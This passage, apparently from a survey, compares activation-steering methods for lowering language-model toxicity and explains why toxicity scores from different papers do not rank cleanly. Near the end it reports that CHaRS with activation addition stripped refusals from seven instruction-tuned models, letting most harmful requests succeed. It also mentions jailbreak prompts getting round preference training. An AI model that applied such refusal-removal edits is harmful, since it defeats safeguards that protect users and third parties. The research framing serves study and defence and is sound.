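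Linear-AcT comes from an Apple team that includes several of AurA's developers, and the team tested both methods on the same models. Linear-AcT lowered toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for AurA. This is the most direct evidence that damping expert neurons isn't the best way to edit neurons. It is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders or concept layers, which the comparison didn't include. A user can see how Linear-AcT scales and shifts each neuron, but the neurons are unnamed and far too many to look through.

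### Edits that vary with the context

A single direction assumes that threats, slurs and sarcastic put-downs all differ from harmless text in the same way. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, dropped this assumption in a method called CHaRS. It sorts toxic activations into groups with centres *a*ᵢ, sorts harmless ones into groups with centres *b*ⱼ, and matches similar groups. The edit is a weighted average of the shifts between matched groups:

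*h*′ = *h* + *α* Σᵢⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ(*h*) (*b*ⱼ − *a*ᵢ)

*q*ᵢⱼ(*h*) = *P*ᵢⱼ *k*(*h*, *a*ᵢ) / Σₘₙ *P*ₘₙ *k*(*h*, *a*ₘ)

*P*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly the method matches toxic group *i* with harmless group *j*, and *k* is a function that grows as *h* gets closer to a group's centre. Suppose there are two toxic groups, threats and slurs, each matched with one harmless group. If the current text is much closer to the threats, the edit might be 90% of the shift for threats plus 10% of the shift for slurs. A user can read these weights, but has to look through each group's examples to find out what the group represents.

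The table shows the share of continuations that a RoBERTa classifier and a Llama 3 judge marked as toxic on 1,000 prompts. It also shows the edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Edit | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 2.93 | 10.77 | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.67 | 4.60 | 14.62 | 51.8 |
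| | CHaRS | 0.53 | 3.63 | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 4.80 | 14.60 | 9.17 | 65.5 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.93 | 7.73 | 9.32 | 64.6 |
| | CHaRS | 1.23 | 4.80 | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43 | 10.27 | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.80 | 6.10 | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| | CHaRS | 1.03 | 4.97 | 10.61 | 73.4 |

Abdullaev and colleagues report up to 43% less toxicity with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT. The 43% comes from Qwen, where the classifier flagged about 10 continuations per thousand as toxic with CHaRS and 18 with Linear-AcT. On Gemma the difference is about one per thousand, which could easily be chance. The judge also rated CHaRS better on all three models, so it probably is somewhat better at reducing toxicity.

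The CHaRS paper claims that its method doesn't reduce general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but its table shows small losses on every model. On Llama, CHaRS raised perplexity by 0.68, compared with 0.15 for Linear-AcT. Part of CHaRS's lead may therefore come from stronger edits rather than better directions.

*GAPS* (2026) starts from two methods that already adapt steering to each token, CAST and DSAS, and adds a gate to every dimension of the steering vector, so the context determines which dimensions change. On Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, the gated versions had equal or lower perplexity at any given level of toxicity. The gates also preserved much more MMLU accuracy on Gemma, but made little difference to it on Qwen. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) likewise edits selected activations instead of whole vectors, and uses RealToxicityPrompts as one of its tests. Both make vector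 steering more like neuron editing, although neither needs the selected dimensions to have a meaning that can be named.

### A nonlinear edit, compared at equal relevance

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained an encoder *e* to compress a vector while removing information about toxicity, and a decoder *d* to rebuild the vector from this code plus a label. Steering means decoding with the label "non-toxic". Replacing the whole vector in this way ruined the text, with a perplexity of 2,807 compared with 3.44 for the unedited model, because small errors in rebuilding added up. They therefore kept the original vector and added only the difference that the label makes:

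*h*′ = *h* + *β* [*d*(*e*(*h*), non-toxic) − *d*(*e*(*h*), toxic)]

A user can compute this difference for one vector at a time but has no fixed direction to inspect, because two neural networks determine the difference.

They tested the edit on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For each prompt, the model wrote its most likely 20-token continuation, which Detoxify scored for toxicity. To compare methods, they varied each one's strength and chose settings at which the continuations matched the prompts' topics about equally well.

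| Topical similarity | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | No edit | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| About 0.35 | Mean matching | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| | Activation addition | 0.076 | 4.03 |
| | MiMiC | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| | Nonlinear edit | 0.074 | 3.81 |
| About 0.30 | Activation addition | 0.047 | 4.98 |
| | MiMiC | 0.034 | 5.28 |
| | Nonlinear edit | 0.037 | 4.77 |
| About 0.26 | Activation addition | 0.029 | 6.60 |
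| | MiMiC | 0.018 | 7.66 |
| | Nonlinear edit | 0.018 | 6.86 |

The nonlinear edit has the lowest toxicity at the weakest setting, MiMiC has the lowest at the middle setting, and the two tie at the strongest. The nonlinear edit has a clearer advantage over MiMiC in perplexity. But each result comes from a single run, so toxicity gaps of 0.003 or 0.004 mean little. When Simai and colleagues ran the unedited model on a different type of GPU, 232 of its 1,000 continuations changed.

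All of these edits change the vector that goes straight into the output matrix, so mean matching always encourages and discourages the same words. The nonlinear edit can vary these words with the context, but at the weakest setting it lowered toxicity barely more than activation addition did. Adapting to context might help more in an earlier layer, where the model could still change what it was about to say.

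The study has another example of the gap between internal readings and output. A toxicity classifier trained on the model's original vectors classified 99% of toxic vectors as harmless after activation addition, but only 71% after the nonlinear edit at its weakest setting. The text was about equally toxic with both methods, so the classifier's results would mislead anyone who used them to choose between the two.

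### Why scores from different papers don't make a ranking

Comparisons across papers are unreliable, as the results for Linear-AcT show. Its developers reported that it lowered toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B. Abdullaev and colleagues followed the same set-up and got factors of 4.4 and 2.5 for Linear-AcT, and 5.5 and 3.9 for CHaRS. CHaRS therefore did better on both models when the same team tested both methods, but it looks worse on both when compared with the original figures for Linear-AcT.

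Most papers differ far more than these two:

| Test | Model | Prompts | Toxicity measure | Before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suau and colleagues (AurA) | Seven models | 5,000 | Probability of toxicity over 25 continuations, RoBERTa | 33–40% |
| Singh and colleagues (MiMiC) | GPT-2 Large | 10,000 non-toxic | Probability of toxicity over 25 continuations, Perspective API | 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues (GCAV) | Llama-2-7b | 1,000 most toxic | Average score, Perspective API | 0.415 |
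| Abdullaev and colleagues (CHaRS) | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | Share of toxic continuations, RoBERTa | 3.4% |
| Simai and colleagues (nonlinear edit) | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | Average score, Detoxify | 0.163 |

Toxicity figures differ between studies even for the unedited Qwen2.5-7B, with 3.4% in one and 0.163 in another. They also depend on the length of the text, since a longer continuation gives the model more chances to write something toxic.

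Papers also accept different losses of fluency. Suppose an unedited model writes toxic text 20% of the time and has a perplexity of 10. Two methods, each tested at three strengths, give these toxicity rates:

| | Perplexity 11 | Perplexity 14 | Perplexity 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Method B | 16% | 9% | 4% |

If one paper tests method A at its weakest strength and another tests method B at its strongest, B seems three times as good (4% toxic text against A's 12%). With the strengths reversed, A seems twice as good (8% against B's 16%). Comparing the methods at equal perplexity removes this distortion, but there may still be no overall winner, because A is better for someone who will accept very little loss of fluency and B for someone who will accept a lot. Comparing them at equal reported strength doesn't solve the problem, because a strength of 1 can be a small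 edit in one method and a drastic one in another.

Some studies from 2026 account for perplexity when comparing how much methods reduce toxicity. *GAPS* compares perplexity at matched toxicity over a range of strengths. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports each method's largest drop in toxicity within a set margin of the original perplexity. *CircuitSteer* (2026) applies one perplexity window to every method it tests, including prompting, steering vectors and SAE features. The window also has a lower limit, which excludes repetitive text with deceptively low perplexity. A margin or window is better than no limit, but one method can still raise perplexity more than another within it. In the example, a perplexity limit of 18 would give toxicity of 8% for A and 4% for B, which hides A's advantage at a perplexity of 11.

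Equal perplexity isn't sufficient either, since fluent text can ignore the prompt. Topical similarity, which Simai and colleagues used, helps detect this, but it is biased when the prompt is abusive, because a continuation that drops the abuse may score as less similar even if it stays on the subject. Human ratings of relevance would avoid some of this bias.

### The practical case for each approach

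The best argument for concept neurons is that operators can inspect them, but this applies mainly to models with a concept layer. In CB-LLM, an operator can calculate how much a named unit added to each word's logit. Operators can also inspect SAE features, but with less certainty, because a feature's name is an interpretation. AurA allows almost no inspection of this kind because it scales a huge number of unnamed neurons. Someone who uses AurA only to reduce toxicity loses little by switching to a steering vector.

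Concept neurons also allow more selective edits than a constant steering vector, which alters even harmless text such as a recipe. Other methods can be selective without concept neurons. GCAV edits only text above its toxicity limit, and MiMiC edits only activation vectors near the average for toxic text.

Expert neurons and published SAEs can steer a model without retraining it, whereas CB-LLM needs fine-tuning first. Steering vectors also avoid retraining, and they take very little time or compute. Zhang and colleagues report that training GCAV's direction takes a few minutes. Rodríguez and colleagues can merge Linear-AcT into the model's existing weights, so it adds no computation during generation. The main drawback of steering vectors is that a direction computed from toxic comments also contains whatever else distinguishes those comments, such as dialect or subject, and has no label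 that would let the user notice this.

Prompting is the only one of these options available to people who use a model through a company's website, since they can't reach its activations. Anyone can read an instruction and change it in seconds. But the model may misapply the instruction, or a user may get the model to ignore it. On Falcon-7B-instruct, instructions to be polite reduced toxicity less than AurA did, though newer models follow instructions much better.

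Preference training builds the change into the weights, so it needs no extra program while the model runs, but jailbreak prompts can still get around it. Rodríguez and colleagues object that it becomes expensive as models grow and can harm other abilities. It is also hard to adjust for a single use. With steering, an operator can lower the strength for one conversation, such as when a novelist wants a foul-mouthed villain, but preference training has no such setting.

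None of these methods protects a model whose weights are public. Abdullaev and colleagues also used CHaRS to remove refusals from seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When they combined it with activation addition, between 80% and 98% of the harmful requests they tested succeeded. Someone with the weights could just as easily leave out or reverse a toxicity edit.

### Tests on instruction-tuned models

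Abdullaev and colleagues didn't test toxicity in those seven models, which are the most relevant to current chatbots. Among the studies of GCAV, MiMiC, Linear-AcT, CHaRS and the nonlinear edit, only Zhang and colleagues measured toxicity in a model they identify as a chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which dates from 2023. Neuron and feature editing have been tested on Falcon-7B-instruct and, in a small experiment, on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. *GAPS* uses newer model families, but its models have only 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

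Results from models that only continue text may not apply to chatbots, which seldom produce abusive text unless provoked. On 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, Llama-2-7b-chat had an average toxicity of 0.096 before any edit, and GCAV-Output lowered it to 0.062. At scores this low, classifier errors could account for much of the remaining measured toxicity.
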